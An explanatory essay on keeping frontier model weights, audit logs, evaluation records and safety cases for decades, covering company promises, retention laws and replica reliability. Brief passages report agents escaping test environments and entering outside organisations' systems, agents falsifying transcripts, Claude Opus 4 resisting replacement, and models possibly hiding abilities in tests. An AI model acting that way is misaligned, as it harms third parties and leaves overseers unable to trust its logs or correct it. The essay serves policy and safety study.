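# Preserving frontier model weights and audit logs for decades: independent copies and the limits of a single institution

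## What would be preserved, and why for decades?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them and usually don't release the models themselves. Instead, users send text to the company's servers and get text back. When the company stops serving a model, outsiders lose access immediately, and whatever remains of the model is on storage the company controls.

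The material to be preserved includes the model's weights, logs of what the model did, records of tests on it, and written arguments that it was safe enough to use. Digital archivists have long argued that data lasts for decades only if separate organisations keep copies in separate places. They developed this principle through work on journals, web pages and scientific data, most of it public. Very little has been published on how it applies to frontier models, where the material is secret, sometimes dangerous to leak, and hard to interpret without its original software.

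Writers in several fields have warned about the disappearance of hosted models. Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, asked developers and policy makers for ways of retiring models that keep research on old versions possible. vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* points out that nobody outside OpenAI can now test the model behind the 2022 launch of ChatGPT or compare it with a newer one. Among archivists, Wiegert (2025), in *Preserving AI*, passed on Thomas Padilla's warning that future scholars may lack a record of today's AI. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes a collection of machine-written text for linguists, reports that the project missed its chance to sample the original GPT-3 and concludes that the model "is probably lost forever". These warnings concern lost access. OpenAI may still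 have the files, but none of these writers was in a position to know.

### Weights

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until a model gives useful answers. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them, and companies commonly store each one in 16 bits, which is two bytes. So a model with one trillion parameters has

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

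of weights. That fits on one ordinary hard drive. This 2 TB file will serve as the running example.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in late 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the size of its weights as about 5.6 TB at two bytes per parameter and about 1.4 TB when rounded to four bits. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the tag "8-bit precision", a format between those two. Rounding can change a model's answers slightly, so an archive should record which version people used.

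Resuming a model's training requires more than its weights. In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count 14 bytes per parameter for a full training snapshot: two for the working weights and twelve for a more precise copy plus two sets of running statistics that the training algorithm maintains. At that rate, the running example grows from 2 TB to 14 TB. The ratio varies in practice. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports that one model needs 923 GB to resume training and about 225 GB to serve. Someone who only wants to run or examine the finished model doesn't need the extra state.

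A finished weights file never changes, since further training produces a new file. Running it requires the full inference bundle, which consists of the weights, the architecture (the plan of how the numbers combine), the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), the code, the settings and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company places before each conversation). *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) reports that a small speech-recognition project records the model archive, evaluation results, prompt, decoding mode, software entry point and checksum, among other items, for each model it adopts. The archive file holds the weights, configuration and tokenizer together, but it still needs a compatible software environment, and the other records are spread across cloud storage, private mirrors and logs.

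### Audit logs

An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a model or its operators did, kept so that others can review it. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through many steps, and the central part of its log is the transcript, which contains the instructions, each command and its result, and the model's written reasoning where the company records it. Incident investigators need these files first, and courts may need them later.

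Logs grow every day that a model runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments and other sources. The company gave no total size, but at a guessed average of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per transcript and about four bytes per token, the collection would take up some 19 TB, more than nine times as much as the example model. Single transcripts can be far longer than that average. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts from one incident at OpenAI, often many millions of tokens each.

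Because logs keep growing, archiving them is different from archiving weights. A custodian, an organisation that holds a copy and is responsible for it, can receive the 2 TB weights file once, but logs must be delivered continually. Somebody also has to decide which logs to keep, based on what seems important at the time.

### Evaluation records and safety cases

An evaluation record contains the tests, prompts, outputs, scores and settings behind a published claim about a model. Its size depends on the number and length of the runs, and ranges from a few dozen short exchanges to a large share of the logs just described. Each run is fixed once it ends, though testers may score it again later. Developers do not hold all of these records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a case in which a government body, the UK AI Security Institute,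 had run the test 43 times. In nine of those runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The complete evaluation history of one model may therefore be split among its developer, a government and several contractors. Future testers need that full history to learn what their predecessors tried.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies publish documents that come close to safety cases under other names. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to catastrophe through their own actions. Two reviews came out with the report, one internal and one from METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic (2025) issued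 the report itself as a separate document, with a contents list that runs to page 69 and includes appendices for test prompts and transcripts. A document of that length takes up a few megabytes, by far the least of the four kinds of material. Regulators, courts and historians would want the reviews as much as the report, because the reviews show which objections people raised at the time.

Safety cases are often revised after they appear finished. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, is dated April 7 but includes a list of changes from April 10. One change clarified that red-teaming, in which testers attack a safeguard to find its weaknesses, had covered one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. Anyone later checking what the company had told the public as of April 8 would need the first version. New documents also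 appear regularly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) with every release and a risk report every three to six months.

### Uses that could need decades

No one has reopened a case involving a large language model after twenty years, because the technology is too new. The known examples span months, and the argument for preserving weights and logs for decades extrapolates from them by analogy with other fields.

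The best evidence so far for keeping full transcripts comes from incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own stored evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which its model Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April. The company managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic would not have found any of these four incidents if it had kept only the scores.

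Transcripts are enough to establish what happened, but investigators have to run the model to learn what else it might have done. For that reason, METR's planned review was to include sampling access to the models as well as the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had no such access to the main model in the OpenAI incident, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either. The agreed scope of their inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances, and nobody could have tested that directly without the model.

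Retesting an old safety claim depends on weights even more, although checking the reasoning of an old safety case takes only the documents. A 2026 test shows what testers could draw out of a model with 2026 methods. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, points out that people have kept finding new abilities in models for months after release, and that a capable model might hide its abilities during a test. Old prompts and outputs cannot settle whether a test missed an ability, because they cover only the questions somebody thought to ask. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds closed models generally unsuitable for research on evaluation, comparison and interpretability (the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings). Much of that work is impossible through a text interface, however long the company keeps the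 interface open.

Litigation also relies mostly on documents that show what a company tested, what it found, and what it told the public and when. Asbestos lawsuits depended on company papers that were decades old because the diseases took that long to appear. Nobody knows whether AI will cause harms that take as long to emerge. If it does, company documents will matter, and an expert witness may also need the weights if the two sides dispute how a model would have behaved.

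The loss to the history of science is already measurable. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. As of June 2026, 71.6% of those relied on at least one version that its maker had deprecated (marked for retirement), and 34.3% on at least one already shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used had been shut down, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official interface. Better documentation would help only in part, but it is still needed, because just 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, and a full set of weights is of limited use to a historian who cannot tell which file a paper used.

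Open publication of the weights would meet most of the historians' needs, and some users want it too. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, describes a campaign to save GPT-4o, which left ChatGPT in February 2026. One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the trained model as an archive and keep the training data and methods private. But publication does not guarantee survival, and the programmer antirez has urged people to make sure that publicly released weights "do not get lost".

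The most speculative reason is a possible obligation to the models themselves. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of released models. Its reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) presents statements by older Claude models that express strong aversion to retirement, and reports less aversion in newer ones. Such statements are weak evidence of experience, since training shapes what a model says about itself. *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* argues, without relying on such statements, that later models will know how companies treated earlier ones and will form expectations from it. A company could run a model again only if it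 had kept the weights in working order, whereas the interviews that Anthropic conducts with models before retirement preserve only a record of stated preferences.

Haggstrom accepts the research and welfare reasons but objects to an unconditional promise. If a company discovers after release that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons, deleting it might be safer than storing it, because a thief could steal the weights or another AI system could copy them out. A reader of the essay suggested keeping such a model offline for study and deleting it on a fixed date. The objection is much stronger for weights than for evaluation records and safety cases, which can be kept after the model is deleted, although some of those also contain dangerous details.

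### Surviving bits, authentic bits and usable material

Keeping any of this for decades means meeting three goals, and success at one does not bring the others.

The stored bits have to survive. Archivists check each replica, a complete copy of the preserved data, with a checksum, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from the whole file. With a good method, changing a single bit gives a different checksum. In a fixity check, archivists re-read the stored data, compute the checksum again and compare it with the recorded one. For the 2 TB example, re-reading takes a little under three hours on a drive that reads 200 megabytes per second. For logs, the archivist closes off each day's entries as a separate file and records a checksum for it.

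Fixity checks matter because storage can develop latent faults, meaning damage that nobody has noticed yet. The example file has 16 trillion bits, and a model with a few wrong ones may still produce fluent text, so even regular use might not expose the fault. If the custodian discovers it only after the other replicas have also been damaged, there is no good copy left to repair it from.

The bits must also be authentic, meaning that the file matches its label. A matching checksum shows only that the data has not changed since somebody recorded the checksum. If someone replaces both the file and the recorded checksum, the new file will pass every fixity check. A record that was false from the start will also pass, and this has already happened with transcripts from the OpenAI incident, where Wijk and colleagues found defects that even perfect storage would have preserved. Agents had falsified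 small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the log showed one command where the agent had run another. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity, and none had times for individual actions.

The preserved material must also be usable. Dvorackova (2026) stresses in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that an AI system's behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on the model, so an archive can hold the complete weights and still not reproduce what users saw. Reproducing it also gets harder as software and hardware age. Logs are difficult to use because of their volume. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits over six days on having AI agents read the records of a single incident, and still expected that they had missed some of those agents' errors.

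## What have AI companies and lawmakers promised to keep?

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. Lawmakers have instead set retention periods for documents and logs, mostly five or ten years.

### Anthropic's promise

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it puts to "significant internal use" from then on. It did not define "significant". The promise does not cover models it trained but never released or used much, or intermediate snapshots from training. The promise lasts for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic called this a small and low-cost first step that would let it bring old models back later.

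Anthropic also promised to write a post-deployment report on each model it retires and to keep the report along with the weights. The report contains Anthropic's analysis of how people used the model and a record of one or more interviews with the model about its development and use. Staff also note any preferences the model expresses about future models, though the company does not promise to act on them. In a trial of the procedure, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to help users who had grown attached to particular models. The company then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a support page for those users.

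Some readers distrusted that neutral answer. In *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions. One reader observed that recent Claude models act more reserved with Anthropic employees, and proposed that trusted outsiders conduct some of the interviews. Mowshowitz doubted that the more expressive answers outsiders get are truer, since both settings influence the model, and suggested gathering many conversations of both kinds. The interview is a company's record of its own product, so it should include a note for future historians on who asked the questions and how.

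One of Anthropic's reasons for the promise was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and when it had no other option, its aversion to shutdown led it to behave in ways that worried the company. A model that expects its weights to survive might have less reason to resist being shut down. Haggstrom rejects this reasoning, arguing that if a company has to choose its policies to avoid provoking a model, it should never have deployed that model.

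Anthropic's published promise doesn't specify a number of copies, a location, an outside holder or a way for outsiders to check. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation*, a philosophical essay on the policy, reads the promise as a commitment only to keep the weights on some piece of hardware. On that reading, one drive with the 2 TB example file would satisfy the promise, though Anthropic very likely keeps more than one copy of anything so valuable.

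The promise also mentions only weights, but running a model takes the whole inference bundle. The essay assumes that Anthropic also means the architecture and inference code, which fits the company's aim of being able to bring models back. The promise doesn't cover audit logs or the evaluation records behind a model's release.

Two months later, Anthropic restated the promise with two changes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values that the company wants its models to have. The company now makes an exception for "extreme cases, such as if we were legally required to delete these weights". It also intends to look for a way to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist.

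The exception partly answers Haggstrom's objection to an unconditional promise. But Anthropic's only example is a legal duty, so it is unclear whether discovering a dangerous ability would also count as an extreme case. Meditations on Digital Minds says that an absolute promise is hard to believe and that one with stated safety conditions would be more credible. An unconditional promise might help in bargaining with a misaligned model, but only if the model believed it.

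The second change is an intention to try, with no successor named. Mowshowitz had already proposed a firmer commitment in November 2025, under which others would take over the weights if Anthropic ceased to exist and hold them until it was safe to release them. Such a custodian would need to agree beforehand, since a failing company may have neither the staff nor the legal freedom to arrange a transfer.

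### The retirement of Claude Opus 3

Anthropic first followed the whole procedure when it retired Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, from February 2026, the company kept the model available to all paying subscribers of its chat service. Developers who want to use it in their own programs can apply for access, which Anthropic intends to grant freely. The company chose Opus 3 for this treatment because many users and researchers, inside and outside Anthropic, found it unusually compelling.

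In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The plan was to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review each essay before posting it but don't edit it, and they intend to veto one only for a strong reason.

Keeping Opus 3 available went well beyond Anthropic's November 2025 promise, which would have allowed the company to store the weights and end all access. Researchers can still test Opus 3 directly and compare it with newer models, but only on Anthropic's computers and with its permission. Continued access therefore did not give a second institution custody of the weights.

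Anthropic also declined to commit to doing the same for every later model. The models it has since retired under the policy include the original Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, both retired in mid-June 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* discusses them as examples of "cold storage," in which the company keeps the weights and may or may not revive the models.

### OpenAI and other companies

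OpenAI's closest thing to such a promise is a 2025 post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying farewell to the original GPT-4. As LatestLY quotes it, Altman wrote that "we will proudly keep your weights on a special hard drive" and give them to historians some day. The post covers only one model and doesn't say when OpenAI would hand over the weights, to which historians or on what conditions. Taken literally, it describes one copy on one drive. The post is light-hearted, so it is poor evidence of how OpenAI stores its models, and it doesn't bind the company.

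OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice period before a model shuts down of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may be shut down with much shorter notice, and safety or legal concerns can shorten all of these periods. The notice periods give customers time to move to another model, but they don't bind OpenAI to keep the model's files after the service ends.

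Supporters of GPT-4o have tried to get a firmer answer, and 量子位 reports that their demands shrank over more than a year. A petition from April 2025 asked OpenAI to keep the model available in ChatGPT, and had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Petitioners called that figure misleading because ChatGPT had been switching people to a newer model automatically and free users could not select GPT-4o.

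A second petition, for release of the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence, drew only 472 signatures. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version openly, and argued that OpenAI's 2024 system card had rated the model's cybersecurity, biological and autonomy risks as low. If OpenAI would not decide on release yet, the coalition wanted it at least to promise publicly not to delete the model. By October 11 OpenAI had not responded, and it was about to withdraw the earliest version of GPT-4o from developers as well.

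Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. That is one well-informed observer's impression from a year ago, and Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI could be keeping all their old weights without having announced it. Google and Meta have also published the weights of some of their models, so many other people have copies, but downloading a model doesn't oblige anyone to keep it.

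### What the law requires

The record-keeping rules of the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that the EU already regulates, listed in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. The duties fall on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name. If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on a frontier model, the firm may be the provider and hold the records, while the weights stay with the company that trained the model.

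The EU AI Act's *Article 18* requires providers of high-risk systems to keep documents available to national authorities for ten years after a system goes on the market or into service. These include technical and quality management documentation and any decisions by the outside bodies that assess such systems. The Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months.

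These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for systems under Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for those under Annex I.

For frontier models, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that accept its safety chapter agree to keep their safety records for ten years after a model goes on the market and records of serious incidents for five years, but this commitment doesn't cover model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

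Two American states have also passed laws that cover record-keeping. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports. They may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must then keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required developers to keep their full safety protocols, and test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. New York amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording may no longer match what developers must do.

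| Rule | Material | Minimum period | Start | Covers weights? | Requires separate copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation and related papers on high-risk systems | 10 years after release | December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya) | Automatic logs under the provider's control | 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |
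| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Safety records of the most capable models | 10 years after release | August 2025 | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Records of serious incidents | 5 years | August 2025 | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Full text of documents published with redactions | 5 years | January 2026 | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Full safety protocols and test records | Deployment plus 5 years | Amended in March 2026 | No | No |

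A company could delete a retired model's weights and still comply with every rule in the table, as long as it kept the required documents. The rules that cover weights aim to protect them from theft. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Regulators have a clear reason to focus on theft, since a stolen model can do harm immediately, while losing a model causes problems only when somebody needs to test it again.

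The starting point of each period matters as much as its length. If a provider must keep documents for ten years from release and sells a system for eight years without a new release, it has to keep them for only two years after withdrawing the system. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act avoided this problem by counting from the end of deployment. Both methods give periods far shorter than the decades-long delays in the asbestos cases.

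Six months is a very short time to keep logs. Anthropic did not find the January 2026 incident in its stored test runs until August. Article 19 would not have applied to those transcripts, which came from the company's own tests, but a company that kept everything for exactly six months would probably have deleted them by then. Keeping logs longer reduces privacy, because logs of real use contain what people typed. Article 19 is therefore subject to other EU law, particularly data protection law, which can require a provider to delete logs that an investigator would later want.

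None of these rules requires a copy outside the company. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to keep the documents "at the disposal of" the authorities, which means it must be able to produce them on request but can store them on its own servers until then. If a provider goes bankrupt or ceases its activity before the ten years are over, each member state determines how the documents remain available, so the arrangements could differ between 27 countries. An escrow rule would settle this by requiring the provider to deposit the documents with a third party at release, while it still has money and staff.

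### Keeping a model without letting anyone use it

Many of the people who want old models preserved also want to run them. Dong and colleagues found 1,348 papers that rest entirely on closed models since shut down, and weights in private storage don't help anyone repeat those experiments. Fiora Starlight objects to removing models from service, so a promise to keep the weights doesn't address her objection. Her essay also suggests that newer Claude models' weaker aversion to retirement may be a sign of harm, because those models may have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

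Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Its support page for users, *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, lists maintenance work and limited capacity as reasons.

The running example shows why serving a model costs so much more than storing it. To answer requests quickly, a company has to hold all 2 TB of weights in the memory of its AI chips. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, that takes

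2,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 25 chips

before counting the extra memory that each conversation needs. At a guessed rent of $3 per chip per hour, keeping them ready all year costs 25 × 8,760 × $3, or about $657,000. Ten retired models of the same size would need 250 chips and ten times the money. Storage is trivial by comparison. Meditations on Digital Minds gives a figure of under $100 a year for one stored copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That number comes from asking three chatbots, none of which could know the size of the file, but it is plausible for something that fits on a hard drive or two.

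Hardware is only part of the expense. Mowshowitz points out that engineers must also keep each old model compatible with changing systems, which becomes more annoying as the number of models rises. He accepts that the cost is real but says he does not know even its order of magnitude, and Anthropic's announcements give no figures. He still thinks companies should keep their major releases accessible, if necessary at a higher price and with slower service.

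The cost argument applies most strongly to instant access for everyone at all hours, which researchers seldom need. If the company loaded the example model for one week a year and let approved researchers queue their experiments, the same 25 chips would cost 25 × 168 × $3, or $12,600. The real bill would be higher because engineers would have to get the old software running each time. Even so, a company that couldn't afford permanent service could probably afford occasional access.

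Janus, a researcher whose replies Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that Anthropic could let a trusted third party run its old models. Unlike the arrangement for Opus 3, this would create a second custodian and a second place from which someone could steal the weights.

Several commentators urged Anthropic to release the weights to everyone, which would end its serving costs. Mowshowitz calls the request unreasonable because the files would expose valuable trade secrets. Janus agrees that companies may protect such secrets and adds, out of concern for the models, that few people would want their own brain made public. A company also can't undo an open release, but it can limit or withdraw supervised access if somebody discovers a dangerous ability.

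Storage alone may do little for the models, even if they have interests that matter morally. Meditations on Digital Minds compares keeping a model's weights to keeping a dead person's DNA to create genetically identical people later. The new people might live well, but the person who died would not have survived. The comparison is imperfect because weights contain a model's psychology, while DNA does not contain a person's. The essay adds a second case, in which someone has an exact double, in mind as well as genes, in a distant galaxy. The double's existence would not let the original person survive death.

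If that is right, the promise may also fail to reassure models, because a capable model could reach the same conclusion about itself. The essay still welcomes the policy, mainly as a precedent for avoiding irreversible decisions, and recommends that Anthropic ask models in their retirement interviews what they think about having their weights preserved.

Access to a model also helps outsiders check that it has been preserved. Subscribers who use Opus 3 would notice within hours if it disappeared, and researchers who had saved its earlier answers might notice if the company replaced it with something else. If a model is in cold storage, outsiders have to trust the company's statement that the file still exists, unless the company agrees to some form of technical proof.

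## Why do extra copies help only if they fail independently?

Ten copies of a file are very safe if each fails independently, but hardly safer than one if a single mistake, such as a deletion command that reaches every copy, can destroy them all. A company that can cheaply keep ten copies of a 2 TB file itself may therefore still need an outside custodian.

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, written in 2005 and published in 2006) quantifies this difference. The paper was written with e-mail, photo sharing and web archives in mind, so applying its results to AI models is an extrapolation, although its formulas don't depend on what the files contain.

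### How a pair of replicas loses data

Baker and colleagues start with two replicas and use each to repair the other. They distinguish two kinds of fault. The custodian notices a visible fault immediately, for example when a drive stops working. A latent fault stays hidden until somebody reads the damaged part of the file. The formulas use five average times:

- MV: the mean time until a replica suffers a visible fault
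- MRV: the mean time to repair a visible fault
- ML: the mean time until a replica suffers a latent fault
- MDL: the mean time between a latent fault and its detection
- MRL: the mean time to repair a latent fault after detection

The pair loses data if the second replica fails before the custodian has repaired the first. Baker and colleagues call this unrepaired period the window of vulnerability. After a visible fault, it lasts on average for the mean repair time (MRV). After a latent fault, it lasts on average for the mean detection time plus the mean repair time (MDL + MRL), because the custodian has to find the damage before repairing it.

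This calculation assumes that faults arrive at random, at a constant rate. The chance of a fault within a time t is then 1 − e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time to a fault. When t is much shorter than M, this is close to t/M, so a drive with a mean of 100 years has about a 1% chance of failing in any one year. Likewise, the chance that a second replica develops a latent fault during the window is about the length of the window divided by ML, the mean time to a latent fault. For a visible fault, the divisor is MV, the mean time to a visible fault.

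Adding up the four combinations gives the rate of data loss, which is one divided by the mean time to data loss (MTTDL):

1/MTTDL = (1/MV) × (MRV/MV + MRV/ML) + (1/ML) × ((MDL + MRL)/MV + (MDL + MRL)/ML)

The terms 1/MV and 1/ML are the rates of first faults, and the brackets after them contain the chance that a second fault occurs before the first is repaired.

So far we have assumed that the replicas fail independently. To allow for dependence, Baker and colleagues multiply the mean time to the second fault by a correlation factor α (alpha) between 0 and 1, where 1 means the replicas are independent. With α = 0.1, the mean time to the second fault is a tenth as long, so a second fault within the window is ten times as likely.

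If latent faults are much more frequent than visible ones, almost all losses come from two latent faults, and the formula shrinks to

MTTDL = α × ML² / (MRL + MDL)

Buying better drives is an expensive way to increase ML. At 2005 prices, an enterprise drive cost 14 times as much per byte as a consumer drive and only roughly halved the chance of failure within five years. The custodian can shorten MDL much more cheaply by running fixity checks more often, because the average wait before detection is half the interval between regular checks.

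### What fixity checks are worth

The example in the 2005 paper uses a drive with an MV of 1.4 million hours, or about 160 years. Latent faults are five times as frequent, which makes ML 280,000 hours, or 32 years. Repairs take 20 minutes.

If nobody checks the drives, a latent fault can go undetected for decades, and the formula for short windows no longer applies. Baker and colleagues instead assume that every latent fault eventually leads to data loss. Under that assumption, the mean time to data loss is 32 years, and the chance of loss within 50 years is 79% (1 − e^(−50/32)).

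With three checks a year, the average wait before detection is two months, or 1,460 hours. The mean time to data loss becomes

280,000² / (1,460 + 0.33) ≈ 53.7 million hours ≈ 6,130 years

and the 50-year risk falls to 0.8%. Making the replicas less independent takes back much of that gain:

| Arrangement | Mean time to data loss | Chance of loss within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No fixity checks | 32 years | 79% |
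| Three checks a year, independent replicas (α = 1) | 6,130 years | 0.8% |
| Three checks a year, α = 0.1 | 613 years | 7.8% |

These numbers are rough even if their assumptions hold. The formula counts first faults in only one of the two replicas, although either can fail first. *Mean time to meaningless* (Greenan, Plank and Wylie) uses a standard formula that counts both, which would double the 0.8% to about 1.6%. The 79% is too high because the calculation treats the first undetected fault as a loss. If latent faults are the only danger, the chance that both unchecked replicas suffer one within 50 years is 0.79², or 62%. Even with these corrections, checks greatly reduce the risk.

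The calculation also assumes that two damaged replicas are useless. Whether this is true for a 2 TB weights file depends on how the custodian recorded the checksums. If there is only one checksum for the whole file, two replicas with flipped bits in different places both fail the check, and the custodian can't easily tell which parts are good. With a separate checksum for each gigabyte, the custodian can find the damaged blocks and replace them with good ones from the other replica.

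Checks matter most for files that nobody uses, such as a retired model in cold storage. Companies worried about theft may prefer to keep such a file offline, but offline copies are harder to check. Somebody has to fetch the tape or drive, load it, read it and return it, and Baker and colleagues warn that this handling causes faults. A trade survey suggests that many organisations skip the work. *Understanding Data Survivability in Archival Storage Systems* (Li, Miller and Long, 2012) reports that about 34% of the companies surveyed never tested whether they could restore data from their tapes. Of those that did, 77% had found failures.

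### Adding a third and fourth copy

For more than two replicas, Baker and colleagues simplify by assuming that the custodian detects every fault at once, so that only MV and MRV matter. After the first fault, the chance that another replica fails during the repair is MRV/(α × MV). With r replicas, this has to happen r − 1 times before the custodian finishes a repair. Multiplying these chances together gives

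MTTDL = α^(r−1) × MV^r / MRV^(r−1)

Each additional replica therefore multiplies the mean time to data loss by α × MV/MRV. For illustration, if a replica fails every 10 years on average and takes 0.1 years (about five weeks) to replace, MV/MRV is 100.

| Replicas | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 years | 100 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 100,000 years | 1,000 years | 10 years |
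| 4 | 10,000,000 years | 10,000 years | 10 years |

In the last column, α cancels the benefit of replication. Once one replica fails, the others will almost certainly fail before anyone can replace it, so four replicas last no longer than one.

The real value of α is highly uncertain. Baker and colleagues used 0.1, a figure they took from an earlier study of disk arrays and called conservative. For their own drives, they calculated a plausible range from 1 down to 0.000002. At the low end, trying to repair one drive soon damages the next, for example because of a bug in the recovery software.

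### One event that destroys every copy

Even a very low α leaves some time between one fault and the next, so fast repair and a large number of replicas can still help. A fire in the only data centre destroys every replica at once, leaving nothing to repair from. Baker and colleagues discuss such common-cause failures in their text. For example, a single human error can damage every replica if one team administers them all, and losing the encryption key makes every replica useless if they all share it. But their formula has no term for these failures, so it wrongly implies that enough replicas can make the risk as small as anyone likes.

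Li and colleagues supply the missing term. Let F_n be the chance that all n storage systems fail separately within some period, and F_c the chance of one event that destroys them all. The total chance of loss is

F = F_n + F_c − F_n × F_c

The last part avoids double-counting cases where both happen. F can never be smaller than F_c, so adding replicas cannot reduce the risk below that of the common cause.

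Li and colleagues consider a mirrored pair of drives in a coastal city in southern California, and assume that a large earthquake on one stretch of the San Andreas fault would destroy the building. These earthquakes have come about 88 years apart on average, so the chance of one within ten years is 1 − e^(−10/88), or about 11%. Adding drives in the same building cannot reduce the ten-year risk of losing the data below that.

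Moving one drive to New York improves the result only slightly. With these figures for how drives age, the chance that both drives wear out within ten years is about 33%. Including the earthquake raises the chance of losing both to 41% if they are in one building, or 39% if they are in separate cities with the same earthquake risk. Separation helps little because most of the losses come from ordinary wear and nobody in the calculation replaces a failed drive. Distance helps much more if somebody also notices a lost copy and replaces it.

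### An illustration with institutions

The same reasoning applies when each copy belongs to a different institution. The inputs below are assumptions because nobody has measured them for AI companies.

Suppose that an institution has a 1% chance per year of losing everything it holds, whether through bankruptcy, a mistaken deletion, an attack or a decision to stop paying for storage. Its chance of losing the example file within 30 years is

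1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

The number of drives doesn't appear in this calculation. If the institution keeps three independent drives, each with a 2% chance of failing per year, and replaces a failed drive within a day, the chance that drive failures alone destroy the file within 30 years is around one in 100 million. A fourth drive would reduce that chance further but leave the 26% unchanged.

Suppose a second institution holds a copy and has the same 1% risk, independent of the first. If nobody replaces a lost copy, the file disappears when both institutions have failed, and the chance of that is 0.26², or 6.8%.

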